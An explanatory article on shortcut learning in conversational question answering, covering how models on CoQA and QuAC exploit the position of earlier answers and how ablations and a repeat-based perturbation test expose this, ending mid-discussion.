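# Shortcut learning in conversational question answering and how to test genuine comprehension

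## The task, the datasets and what counts as a shortcut

Conversational question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system reads a passage and answers a series of linked questions about it. Later questions may depend on earlier ones. For example, "Where?" makes sense only in light of what came before it in the conversation. The task grew out of older reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD, a 2016 dataset in which every question stands alone. It became a field of its own in August 2018, when two research groups released the large English datasets CoQA and QuAC. Today most people know the task from chatbots, where a user supplies a document, asks a question about it and then asks follow-up questions.

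Researchers built these datasets to measure reading comprehension, but the earlier turns of a conversation also give clues to the next answer. People tend to ask about neighbouring parts of a text in turn, and each answer already given leaves one fewer candidate. A shortcut is a rule that exploits such regularities, and it can let a system score well while reading little of the text.

### The task

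In symbols, the system receives a passage P, a history q₁, a₁, …, qₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁ (the earlier questions with their answers) and the current question qₖ. It has to produce the answer aₖ. Take this invented passage:

> Mira and her brother Tom opened a bakery in Leeds in 2009. Mira baked the bread, and Tom kept the accounts. A flood closed the shop in 2015, and Tom moved to York to teach. Mira reopened the bakery a year later in a former chapel.

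Four linked questions about it might run like this:

| | Question | Answer | What the history contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | Who opened the bakery? | Mira and Tom | Nothing |
| q₂ | Which of them baked? | Mira | "Them" means Mira and Tom |
| q₃ | What did the other one do? | kept the accounts | "The other one" means Tom, because the last answer was Mira |
| q₄ | Where did he go after the flood? | York | Very little: Tom is the only man in the passage |

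The answer to "What did the other one do?" (q₃) depends on the previous question. If q₂ had been "Which of them kept the accounts?", the answer to q₃ would be "baked the bread". Real conversations also contain questions like this. *FlowQA* (Huang, Choi and Yih, 2018) describes a CoQA story in which the right answer to "What did he feel?" is "lonely" while the conversation is about a father's funeral, and "we saved each other" once it has moved on five years. "Where did he go after the flood?" looks just as dependent because it contains a pronoun, but someone who joined the conversation late could answer it from the passage alone.

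### CoQA and QuAC

Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) built *CoQA* by pairing crowd workers as questioner and answerer, both of whom could see the passage. Whenever a questioner typed a word that occurred in the passage, the interface suggested a paraphrase. The answerer highlighted a span as evidence, the interface copied it into the answer box, and the answerer edited the copy into a natural reply. So every answerable CoQA question has a free-form answer and a span that supports it. The passages come from seven kinds of text, including children's stories, school exams and news.

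*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) hid the text from the person asking questions. This "student" saw the heading of one section of a Wikipedia article and the article's opening paragraph, and tried to learn as much as possible about the section. The "teacher" had the whole section but could reply only by selecting one continuous span of at most 30 tokens (roughly, words) or by saying that the text held no answer. The teacher could add a yes or no, and also signalled whether the topic was worth pursuing.

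People ask different questions when they can't see the text, as QuAC students can't, than when they can see what the passage will answer, as CoQA questioners can. In a sample of 100 QuAC questions, Choi and colleagues found 54 that were requests for something other than a simple fact and 11 of the "Anything else?" type, which, according to *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021), students use when they run out of things to ask. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, labelled the questions on 50 passages from each dataset. Requests for more detail on the current topic made up 72% of the questions in CoQA and 55% in QuAC, where jumps to a new topic were more common (35% against 22%). The figures below come from the two datasets' own papers, except for the last row, which is from Yatskar.

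| | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the passage | both workers | the answerer only |
| Number of questions | about 127,000 | about 98,000 |
| Questions per conversation | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| Form of the answer | free text, with an evidence span | a span of the passage |
| Average answer length | 2.7 words | 14.6 tokens |
| Yes/no questions | 19.8% | 25.8% |
| Unanswerable questions | 1.3% | 20.2% |
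| Sentences of the passage that the questions cover | 63% | 28% |

To estimate how many questions need the conversation history, Reddy and colleagues examined 150 CoQA questions by hand. About 30.5% could be answered on their own, 49.7% referred back explicitly with a word such as "he" or "it", and 19.8% referred back implicitly, as in "Where?" For QuAC, Choi and colleagues report that 44% of questions refer to something earlier in the conversation and 61% refer to the subject of the article, with some doing both.

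Counts like these probably overstate the need. A pronoun is easy to resolve when the passage has only one obvious person it could refer to. In *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, Chiang, Ye and Chen (2020) observed that all the personal pronouns in a QuAC conversation often refer to a single person, who is often the passage's main figure.

### Scoring answers with F1

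Both datasets score answers by F1, a measure of word overlap. Precision is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference's words that turn up in the system's answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and papers usually multiply it by 100. CoQA's scorer first drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

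Suppose the question is where Mira reopened the bakery and the reference is "in a former chapel", which is three words when articles are not counted. If a system correctly replies "She reopened it in a former chapel", three of its six counted words match, so its precision is 3/6, its recall is 3/3 and its F1 is 66.7. If a system wrongly replies "in a former school", two of its three counted words match, so its precision and recall are both 2/3 and its F1 is also 66.7.

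Extra reference answers reduce the problem. Reddy and colleagues collected three more answers to every CoQA test question, and Choi and colleagues collected four more for QuAC. Each round of scoring leaves out one reference and takes the system's best match among the rest. The final score is the average over the rounds, which makes human and system scores comparable. Answers to unanswerable QuAC questions get either full credit or none. People score 88.8 on CoQA and about 81 on QuAC by this measure. A system that can only select spans loses little even on CoQA, because most of the free-form answers are light edits of a span. Yatskar calculated that a perfect span-picker that could also answer yes, no or unknown would score 97.8.

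F1 can also depend heavily on habits of phrasing. FlowQA, the 2018 system of Huang and colleagues, scored 76.2 on CoQA and 64.6 on QuAC. In *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose language model from Meta, on both datasets and gave it the correct passage. It scored 83.9 on CoQA but only 38.0 on QuAC. FlowQA's lead on QuAC is weak evidence that it reads Wikipedia far better than Llama, because FlowQA had tens of thousands of QuAC questions from which to learn where teachers tend to start and stop a span, while Llama had only an instruction. Alushi and colleagues connect high F1 with datasets whose answers are concise. Some of FlowQA's lead could also come from shortcuts, and F1 alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

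### How the history reaches the model

The simplest way to include the conversation history is to put the earlier questions and answers, as text, before the current question. *SDNet* (Zhu, Zeng and Huang, 2018) did this with the previous two turns, after finding that F1 on CoQA rose from 69.4 with no history to 76.7 with one turn and 78.0 with two, then fell to 77.4 with three. Other systems use the whole history, or a component trained to select the relevant turns. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the variants.

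Another method marks the earlier answers in the passage. The model receives each word of the passage as a list of numbers, with an added signal for whether the word belonged to an earlier answer. Choi and colleagues chose this method for their QuAC system after putting earlier questions in front of the current one brought no gain in first trials. It also works for CoQA, where the evidence spans can be marked. A mark directly conveys where the last answer was, but it conveys what the answer was only if the model uses the marked words.

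Chat models receive the conversation history as chat turns. *ChatQA* (Liu, Ping and colleagues, 2024) puts a general instruction first, then the passage, then the conversation, with questions labelled as the user's and answers as the assistant's. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a plainer layout for QuAC: article title, background paragraph, section text, and at least two earlier question-answer pairs before the question to be scored. In the chat format, answers that crowd workers wrote in 2018 appear as the model's own previous replies.

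The standard evaluation in every format supplies a gold history, which contains the correct, human-written answers to earlier questions. A system that would have answered q₂ incorrectly still receives the correct a₂ before answering q₃.

Three early systems come up often in research on shortcuts. FlowQA answers the current question using the internal representations it formed while answering earlier ones, and it also marks earlier answers in the passage. Chiang and colleagues adapted BERT, a network that Google pretrained on large amounts of text, to conversation by putting the earlier questions before the current one and marking the earlier answers. SDNet feeds BERT's word representations into another network and takes the conversation history only as text.

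Large language models have replaced all three. Liu and colleagues write that most earlier work fine-tuned a specialist model for each domain or dataset, whereas a general model answers without this training. CoQA remains in use, though not always as a conversation. The main experiments in *CHORD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting invented answers, use only the first question of each CoQA conversation, the only one with no conversation history. *CHORD* drops the other questions to avoid near-duplicate examples.

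### Shortcuts, and a working test of comprehension

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts, defining them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons as a toy experiment. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify by location. Both location and shape fit the training labels, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended rule.

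Similarly, in the bakery example, the rule "for a *where* question, give the first place name after the last answer" yields York at q₄, which is correct. It still yields York if we replace q₄ with "Where did she reopen the shop?"

In conversational question answering, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without the reading the question was meant to require. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, but in practice people mostly disagree about borderline cases. A system that answers a question about a bakery by locating the next place name is clearly using a shortcut, because the question was not written to test that.

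Comprehension is harder to define. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) point out in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* that there is no agreed account of it even for people. They propose three conditions for competence at a task: the system performs it correctly, relies mainly on information that a competent human would also find relevant, and keeps doing so when the material changes in ways that would not trouble such a human. For a conversation, a working test based on these conditions is whether the answer depends on the relevant facts in the passage and on what the question means in context.

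Both halves of the test are easy to try. If we change York to Hull in the passage, the answer to "Where did he go after the flood?" should become Hull. If we change q₂ so that its answer is Tom, the answer to "What did the other one do?" should change from the accounts to the bread. If we add a sentence about the weather between two answers, the answers should stay the same.

A system can mishandle the history in two opposite ways. It may ignore the history, treating "What did the other one do?" as if it opened the conversation and choosing between Mira and Tom more or less at random. Or it may use the history as a substitute for reading. For example, it may find the last answer, "Mira", and return the next clause that describes a job, without working out who "the other one" is. The substitute can be the position of the last answer or, in ShARC, a dataset of conversations about rules, the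 last yes or no.

Removing the conversation history can expose a system that ignores it, because that system's score won't drop. But it can't separate a system that uses the history as a shortcut from a good reader, because both do much worse without it. Reddy and colleagues found that people answering 300 CoQA questions of one or two words each scored 19.9 F1 with no history, 79.8 with only the previous question and answer, and 86.4 with the full history. SDNet loses 8.6 points without its history, which Zhu and colleagues took to show the importance of context. That drop is equally consistent with a system that resolves "the other one" and a system that uses the last answer to guess where to look.

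A more telling experiment has to separate the parts of the conversation history, for instance by removing the words of the earlier answers while leaving their positions. Chiang and colleagues start from the premise that if scores reflect comprehension of what was said in the conversation, a model trained without access to it should not score high.

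## How the place of the last answer gives away the next one

In a conversation about a text, the next answer often lies close to the last one, so the position of the last answer is a clue, or position cue, to where the next one is.

### Why consecutive answers lie close together

Reddy and colleagues divided each CoQA passage into ten equal chunks and recorded which chunk held the evidence for each answer. Early questions concentrated on the first few chunks, and later ones moved down the passage. From one question to the next, the evidence often stayed in the same chunk or moved to a neighbouring one. CoQA's questioners could see the passage, so they may have asked about its contents in order.

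QuAC's students could not see the text, yet their questions tend to follow its order too. Choi and colleagues divided each section into twelve chunks and found that the next answer came most often from the same chunk as the last one or from an adjacent chunk. Most conversations touched only three to six of the twelve. The choice of articles about people probably explains part of this. A section of a biography tends to run in order of time, so a student who keeps asking what happened next will follow the text without seeing it. The 30-token limit on answers may also contribute, because a short answer leaves out nearby details that the student can then ask about.

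QuAC's "Anything else?" questions ask for more of the same kind of information. Articles usually keep such information together, as Chiang and colleagues point out, so the answer also tends to be near the previous one. In one conversation about a writer called Gardner, an answer gives his view that research into the paranormal amounts to "tempting God". The student then asks "Did he make other statement related to this?", and the answer is in the very next sentence, about tests of prayer. A system could find that sentence without knowing what "this" meant. Pronouns seldom prevent this shortcut from working, because neighbouring sentences mostly concern the same people.

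QuAC's collection rules may have strengthened the pattern. Choi and colleagues paid workers an average of $0.33 per completed question, with the rate rising as the conversation got longer, and discarded conversations with fewer than three questions. A conversation ended after twelve answered questions, when either partner quit, or once the student had asked more than two questions that the text could not answer. A student who jumped to a new topic therefore risked ending the conversation before the best-paid questions. Chiang and colleagues suspect that workers asked cautious questions that the text would very likely answer, and that this shortened the distance between answers, but they report no experiment that tests this. CoQA's conversations also stay close to the last answer, so QuAC's rules are probably only part of the cause.

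### Guessing from position alone

The QuAC paper does report a baseline that predicts from the position of the previous answer. Choi and colleagues call it the transition matrix. From the training conversations, they estimated for every pair of chunks i and j

T(i, j) = (answers in chunk i followed by an answer in chunk j) ÷ (answers in chunk i followed by any answer),

with an extra chunk to stand for "no answer". The baseline looks up where the last answer was and picks the next one accordingly. It never sees a word of the question or the passage. Its F1 on the test set is 31.5, and the table puts that figure beside the others from the same paper. BiDAF++, the strongest system there, is a neural network that was among the best on SQuAD not long before.

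| System | F1 on QuAC's test set |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 15.6 |
| The sentence most similar in meaning to the question | 20.8 |
| Always "no answer" | 22.5 |
| Transition matrix | 31.5 |
| Simple classifier using word overlap, position and history | 33.9 |
| BiDAF++ without history | 50.2 |
| BiDAF++ with the last answer marked | 59.0 |
| BiDAF++ with the last two answers marked | 60.1 |
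| People | 81.1 |

Choosing a sentence by position alone scores twice as high as choosing one at random, and more than ten points higher than choosing the one closest to the question. When Choi and colleagues also marked the unanswerable questions for the baseline, it reached 42.6 F1. Always saying "no answer" earns 22.5, so the other 20.1 points come from the 77.5% of questions that have an answer, an average of about 26 F1 on those questions.

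That score looks low because F1 is a harsh measure of a guess about location. A chunk of a test section is about 37 tokens long and the average test answer is about 12, so a system that always returned the right chunk in full would have a precision of about one third and an F1 of only about 50.

Choi and colleagues conclude that nobody can solve QuAC by ignoring the text of questions and answers, and the gap between 42.6 and 81.1 supports this. A cue that is weak by itself can still greatly help a system that also reads the question, because it narrows the search. Marking the last answer in the passage raised BiDAF++'s score by 8.8 points, although the system received no words from the earlier questions, only the turn number. With the last two answers marked, the share of questions on which it matched the average person was 6 percentage points higher where the teacher had just encouraged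 a follow-up than where the teacher had discouraged one. BiDAF++ without history showed no such difference, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its lacking the location of the last answer.

The gain may still come from something other than position, because a mark also shows the system the words of the last answer. Huang and colleagues found that marking the previous answer raised FlowQA's score by 5.2 points on QuAC (from 59.0 to 64.2) but by only 1.2 on CoQA (from 75.0 to 76.2). They suggest that QuAC's open questions often have several valid answers, and that the meaning of a follow-up question depends on which one the teacher chose. If a student asks about someone's childhood and the teacher picks a sentence about school, "Did she enjoy it?" is about school, and the system needs to know the teacher's answer to understand the question.

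### Keeping the places and removing the words

Chiang and colleagues separated the two kinds of information with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a model's input to measure what that part contributes. They trained some models with the full history and some with none. They gave a third group only the positions of the earlier answers, by marking those places in the passage, replacing the words there with zeros, and withholding the earlier questions. For a fourth group, they removed the marks and kept the rest of the history. FlowQA and BERT receive earlier answers only through the marks, so this left BERT with the earlier questions, and FlowQA with those questions and its intermediate computations from answering them.

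Each figure below is an average over three training runs, scored on the dataset's validation set. SDNet normally takes the history as text alone, so the researchers added marks to it.

| Dataset | Model | Full history | Places only | History without places | No history | Benefit recovered by places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | FlowQA | 64.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 | 54.1 | 81% |
| QuAC | BERT | 63.6 | 62.2 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 83% |
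| CoQA | FlowQA | 76.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 63.4 | 60% |
| CoQA | SDNet | 76.4 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 70% |

The last column is the gain from places alone divided by the gain from the full history. For FlowQA on QuAC that is (62.4 − 54.1) ÷ (64.4 − 54.1), or 8.3 ÷ 10.3.

On QuAC, then, a model can get more than four fifths of the benefit of the conversation without seeing any of its words. Huang and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this, because the model can't learn from a blanked-out span which of several valid answers the teacher chose. Their explanation might account for some of the remaining 17 to 19%, but that share has to cover the words of both the earlier questions and the earlier answers, since the researchers withheld both.

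Without the marks, FlowQA still recovers about half of the benefit on QuAC (5.2 points of 10.3). This share and the 81% add up to more than 100%, so earlier answers' places and earlier questions must often help with the same answers, and a model that has both might be using either. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how much of FlowQA's ability rests on position. The ablation shows how a model could get a QuAC score. To learn what a model with both relies on, researchers have to interfere with it after training, for example with the repeat attack, in which Chiang and colleagues lengthen the distance between consecutive answers.

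On CoQA the order is reversed. The history without places helps nearly as much as the full history, and places alone help less than they do on QuAC. Even 60 and 70% may be too high. QuAC answers are often whole sentences, so blanking them out hides almost everything the teacher said. CoQA answers are short, and the surrounding text can give them away. If we blank out "Mira" in "Mira baked the bread, and Tom kept the accounts", a model can still work out from the first sentence of the passage who the baker was.

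The length of the answers may also explain why position matters less on CoQA. A gap of ten words is shorter than an average QuAC answer but almost four times as long as an average CoQA answer, so knowing that the next answer is close to the last one narrows down its location much less in CoQA. Chiang and colleagues add that a short answer can often be identified from its own sentence. To check this, they shuffled the sentences of every CoQA passage and tested models that had trained without marks. FlowQA dropped from 76.8 to 71.7 and SDNet from 75.7 to 70.1. These small losses suggest that, for most CoQA questions, a model can find the right sentence wherever it appears. The models therefore don't seem to depend much on the position cue, but they also seldom have to connect one sentence with another, which weakens CoQA as a test of reading.

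### Marks in the passage against history as text

Other experiments comparing ways of giving a model the history had similar results. *GraphFlow* (2019) describes a system that receives the previous two turns as text, along with marks in the passage showing the earlier answers. It scored 78.3 on CoQA. Without the earlier questions it scored 78.2, without the text of the earlier answers 77.7, and without the marks 76.6, about the same as with no history (76.7). These differences are small, but even on CoQA the marks helped most.

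Gekhman and colleagues (2022) made the most careful comparison in *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering*. Earlier papers had often changed both the language model and the treatment of the history, so nobody could tell which had raised the score. Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt six methods on one language model, Longformer, which can process a long passage and a long conversation together. They measured each method by its percentage gain in F1 over the same model without history.

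One method gives the model the whole history as text. Another uses a second model to rewrite the question so that it stands alone, then discards the history. For example, "Where did he go?" becomes "Where did Tom go after the flood?" A third gives the model both the rewritten question and the history, and a fourth, ExCorD, uses rewritten questions only during training. The remaining two mark earlier answers in the passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns. HAE uses one embedding for all earlier answers, while PosHAE uses a separate one for each turn.

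Gekhman and colleagues then added their own method, MarCQAp, which writes the marks into the passage as ordinary text. It puts a number in angle brackets at the start and end of every earlier answer to show how many turns ago that answer came. The model receives the marked passage and the current question, but none of the earlier questions.

They trained every method on QuAC. To see whether the gains would transfer, they also tested the models on five kinds of CoQA passage and on three topics (cooking, films and travel) from DoQA, a dataset built from an online forum.

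| Method | F1 on QuAC | Gain on QuAC | Average gain in new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 60.4 | | |
| History as text | 65.8 | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| Rewritten question | 64.6 | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| Rewritten question and history as text | 67.3 | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| ExCorD | 67.5 | 11.8% | 14.1% |
| HAE (embedding marks) | 69.0 | 14.2% | 7.2% |
| PosHAE (embedding marks for each turn) | 69.8 | 15.6% | 4.6% |
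| MarCQAp (textual marks) | 70.2 | 16.2% | 19.6% |

All three marking methods beat all the others on QuAC. Rewriting the question to stand alone brought the smallest gain, though such a question should contain most of what a reader needs from the conversation. Mistakes by the rewriting models will have reduced the gain somewhat, but even a perfect rewrite would not show where the last answer was in the passage.

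To find out which property of the marks mattered, Gekhman and colleagues trained variants of MarCQAp on a tenth of QuAC. The model scored 52.9 with no history, 53.8 with marks in random places, and 59.6 with plain, unnumbered marks around the earlier answers. Numbering the marks raised the score to 61.3. Plain marks around the earlier answers thus account for 6.7 of the 8.4 points that the full method gained, or about 80%.

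Earlier questions barely improved MarCQAp's score on QuAC. Adding the whole history as text to the marks on earlier answers raised the score from 61.3 to 61.5, which was not statistically significant. Writing each earlier question into its mark lowered the score to 59.2. The model could still read the marked words in all of these variants, so the results can't separate the effect of place from that of content the way Chiang and colleagues' blanked-out passages can. Still, a system that understood follow-up questions would presumably benefit from seeing the previous question, and MarCQAp did about as well without it.

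The embedding marks did badly outside QuAC. On cooking questions from DoQA, HAE scored 45.0 and PosHAE 45.6, both below the 46.9 of the model without history. They also needed a lot of data. After training on only 800 questions, PosHAE scored 40.5, against 45.0 for no history. Textual marks in the same places transferred better than anything else in the study, so it is unlikely that the embedding marks had taught the model a habit peculiar to QuAC's crowd workers. Gekhman and colleagues blame the extra embeddings, which a model has to learn from scratch and which can overfit to the training domain. If they are right, knowing where in the text the last answers came from is useful in many kinds of conversation, though that doesn't settle whether it is a legitimate clue.

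A system can score high without marks. The best published result on QuAC's hidden test set at the time, 74.9, came from RoR, which took the history as plain text, while a larger version of MarCQAp reached 74.0. But a capable model can still locate the last answer from plain text, because QuAC's answers are copied verbatim from the passage. It can find the same words there and look at what comes next. A chat model that receives the conversation as a series of turns can do the same.

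### Why training finds the cue

A model trained on QuAC is not told to rely on the position of the last answer, and it could learn to follow the conversation instead. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines why models so often learn the easier rule. The researchers built pairs of examples from SQuAD, each with a version that a shortcut can solve and a version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase. For instance, the question is "When did Luther graduate?" and the passage says that he received his master's degree in 1506. In the harder version, the passage also gives the year he entered university, so the model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version leaves out the sentence with the other year, so a model can answer correctly just by matching "when" to a date.

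Because the two versions are otherwise almost identical, Lai and colleagues could vary the share of shortcut questions in training without changing anything else. BiDAF, a simpler relative of BiDAF++, scored 69 F1 on the harder questions when trained only on those, and 55 when 90% of its training questions were shortcut versions. Its scores on shortcut questions barely changed with the mixture.

They also measured how hard each kind of question was to learn. BERT needed about 250 training steps to reach 90 F1 on the shortcut questions and about 350 on the harder ones. They then blocked part of BERT's last layer to see how much of the network each kind required. Reaching 91 F1 took 96 units for the shortcut questions and 384 for the harder ones.

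In mixed training, the models improved on shortcut questions first, but what happened next depended on the mixture. When BiDAF trained on 90% harder questions, the gap between its scores on shortcut and harder questions peaked at 27 points, then shrank to 24 as it began to recognise paraphrases. When it trained on 90% shortcut questions, its score on the harder ones stayed roughly flat after the first few hundred steps. This fits well with Lai and colleagues' explanation that training changes a model in response to its errors, so once a shortcut has removed most of the errors, little pushes the model to learn anything harder.

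Unlike that study, *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) examined a shortcut based on the answer's position. When models were trained on data where several shortcuts all worked, those that select spans preferred the position shortcut. Models that had learned a preferred shortcut tended to sit in a deeper and flatter region of the loss surface, meaning that their training error was lower and small changes to their weights did not raise it much. Encouragingly, the shortcuts that were easiest to learn also took the smallest proportion of counterexamples to prevent.

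In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested an extreme case of position bias. They trained BERT only on the SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage, about a third of the training set (28,263 of 87,599). This model scored 37.48 F1 on SQuAD's ordinary development set, while a model trained on a random sample of the same size scored 85.06. The first-sentence model had learned to read the first sentence competently and disregard the rest, scoring 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else.

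Span-picking models are especially open to this, because their output is itself a position: they assign every word a probability of being the start or the end of the answer. Ko and colleagues used that fact to design a remedy. During training they combined the model's probabilities with a fixed record of where the training answers lie,

p̂ᵢ ∝ exp(log pᵢ + g · log bᵢ),

where pᵢ is the model's own probability for word i, bᵢ reflects how often training answers fall in that word's sentence, and g is a weight that the model learns for each example. The fixed term already explains why the answers are in the first sentence, so the model gains nothing by learning it again and has to learn what else distinguishes an answer. At test time they removed the fixed term and used pᵢ alone. BERT, still trained only on first-sentence answers, rose from 37.48 to 81.64. Shuffling the sentences of the training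 passages did about as well (81.90), though at the price of training the model on scrambled text.

An ordinary skew did much less harm. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, where a third of the answers are in first sentences, scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the others. So an uneven distribution doesn't by itself make a model guess by position. SQuAD questions usually contain enough information to find the answer, and a preference for the first sentence would often be wrong. Models are more likely to rely on position when the question gives less information. *Look to the Right* (2022) studies bias in where an answer lies relative to the words that the question shares with the passage. It reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 87.94 on questions that shared words with the text around the answer, and 67.11 on questions that shared none.

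QuAC's questions give very few clues to the answer, and "Anything else?" gives almost none. The position of the previous answer, by contrast, is very easy to use, since FlowQA receives it as a single yes-or-no signal on each word of the passage. In the ablation by Chiang and colleagues, FlowQA scored 62.4 on QuAC with that signal and the current question. Adding the full text of earlier questions and answers raised its score by only 2.0 points, and BERT's by 1.4. A model in training can therefore gain only about that much on QuAC by learning to use what people said in the conversation.

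## Moving, masking and hiding earlier answers at test time

Retraining FlowQA on positions alone showed what a model can learn from them, but it produced a different network. To find out whether the ordinary FlowQA follows the conversation or just looks near the last answer, researchers have to change the trained model's input and see how its answers change.

Removing information only at test time can give very different results from removing it during training as well. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each image in a large photograph collection with a constant value. A network trained on intact images classified 76.7% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. A network trained on damaged images from the start reached 63.5% on damaged images. Most of the useful information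 was therefore still there, but the first network couldn't use it because it had not been trained on such images. A drop in accuracy at test time can thus mean that the model relied on what was removed, or only that the input differs from its training data. Any test on a finished model needs some way to distinguish these explanations.

### How the repeat attack works

The repeat attack of Chiang and colleagues is a perturbation test, which means that it changes the input in a way whose effect on the right answer is known. Here the right answer should stay the same. Suppose a QuAC student asks about the bakery passage, "How did they share the work?", and the teacher selects "Mira baked the bread, and Tom kept the accounts." The student then asks, "What happened after that?", and the teacher selects the next sentence, about the flood. The attack inserts a copy of each answer straight after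 the original:

> Mira and her brother Tom opened a bakery in Leeds in 2009. **Mira baked the bread, and Tom kept the accounts.** *Mira baked the bread, and Tom kept the accounts.* A flood closed the shop in 2015, and Tom moved to York to teach. *A flood closed the shop in 2015, and Tom moved to York to teach.* Mira reopened the bakery a year later in a former chapel.

The copies are in italics. The sentence in bold is marked as the earlier answer when the model answers the second question. Only the original is marked, so the copy after it looks like any other unused text.

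The passage still states the same facts in the same order, and the student has already heard how Mira and Tom shared the work, so the flood is still the right answer. But the flood sentence used to follow the last answer immediately, and now nine words separate them. A model that simply takes the sentence after the last answer was right before the attack. Now it tells the student about the bread and the accounts again. (That reply would still earn an F1 of 21, for the words "and" and "Tom".)

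As filler, a copy of the last answer has an advantage over a new sentence, because the copy is never a good reply to a question like "What happened after that?" or "Anything else?" If the attack instead inserted a remark about the weather in Leeds, a model could reasonably give that remark as its answer.

One real example from Chiang and colleagues is about the actor Gary Oldman. The first answer describes his comeback role in the Harry Potter films, and the student then asks, "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" FlowQA and BERT both returned the next sentence, about his part in *Batman Begins*, when given the original passage, but repeated the Harry Potter sentence when given the attacked one.

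CoQA's answers are too short to put much distance between anything, so there the attack repeats the whole sentence that contains the answer.

### Separating position from other damage

Repetition might upset a model for reasons that have nothing to do with the last answer. A span-picking model could, for example, start its answer in one copy and end it in the other. Chiang and colleagues therefore also attacked models that had trained without marks on the earlier answers. These models read the same repetitive passages but had no marked position to follow, so they serve as a control. The effect of position is then a difference between two drops:

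position effect = (drop with marks) − (drop without marks).

For FlowQA on QuAC this is (64.4 − 53.3) − (59.3 − 56.9) = 11.1 − 2.4 = 8.7 points.

| Dataset | Model | F1 with marks, before and after | Drop | F1 without marks, before and after | Drop | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | FlowQA | 64.4 → 53.3 | 11.1 | 59.3 → 56.9 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| QuAC | BERT | 63.6 → 55.3 | 8.3 | 58.0 → 56.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
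| CoQA | FlowQA | 76.9 → 72.0 | 4.9 | 76.8 → 72.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| CoQA | SDNet | 76.4 → 71.8 | 4.6 | 75.7 → 70.9 | 4.8 | −0.2 |

On QuAC, the attack removed the benefit of the conversation, lowering FlowQA and BERT to about the scores they get when trained with no history (54.1 and 55.3). The models without marks scored lower on ordinary passages but higher on attacked ones.

Chiang and colleagues also sorted the QuAC questions by the distance between the answer and the previous answer. Both models were most accurate when this distance was short, and the attack lowered their accuracy most on those same questions, which is where it would most affect a model that follows the position of earlier answers.

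On CoQA, the position effect is close to zero, well within the variation between training runs, and FlowQA's losses were similar at every distance. The repetition therefore hurts these models for some reason other than the position of the last answer. The attack may also be a weaker test on CoQA, because two consecutive answers often come from the same sentence. In a story about a kitten called Cotton, for example, "white" and "in a barn" are both in the opening sentence, so a copy inserted after that sentence leaves them as close together as before.

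### Follow-up questions

QuAC's annotations show which questions follow up on the previous one. These questions are the most likely to need the conversation, so a model that understood conversations should have an advantage on them. Under attack, however, FlowQA and BERT lost about twice as many points on follow-up questions as on the rest. FlowQA lost 14.6 points on follow-ups and 7.2 on the others, and BERT lost 11.0 and 5.5.

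Before the attack, each model's scores on follow-up questions and changes of topic were within a point of each other. FlowQA probably relied more on the previous answer's position for follow-ups, since their answers are especially likely to be next to it, but you couldn't tell this from the ordinary scores. Chiang and colleagues don't report the same split for the models without marks, so some of the extra loss on follow-ups could have another cause. Any such effect is probably small, because those models lost only 2.4 and 1.5 points over all questions.

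### Masking the words and hiding the places

The repeat attack separates neighbouring answers but keeps the marks and the words. Chiang and colleagues ran two more tests on the same trained models. The masking test replaces the words of earlier answers in the passage with zeros but keeps the marks and the earlier questions. For FlowQA, which carries over its computations from earlier turns, it also resets what the network had stored for those words. The other test removes the marks but keeps the words.

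| Dataset | Model | Unchanged | Answer words masked | Answer places hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | FlowQA | 64.4 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| QuAC | BERT | 63.6 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| CoQA | FlowQA | 76.9 | 71.2 | 76.7 |
| CoQA | SDNet | 76.4 | 73.5 | 73.7 |

The masking results suggest that BERT used the words of the earlier answers, though the repeat attack alone might suggest that it ignored them. If BERT only found the marked answer and took the next sentence, blanking the marked words should barely lower its score. Instead, its score fell by 11.0 points, to below that of the version with no history. BERT could have learned to do without those words, since it scored 62.2 when trained with the answers blanked out and without the earlier questions.

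I would not read the full 11.0 points as use of the conversation, though.

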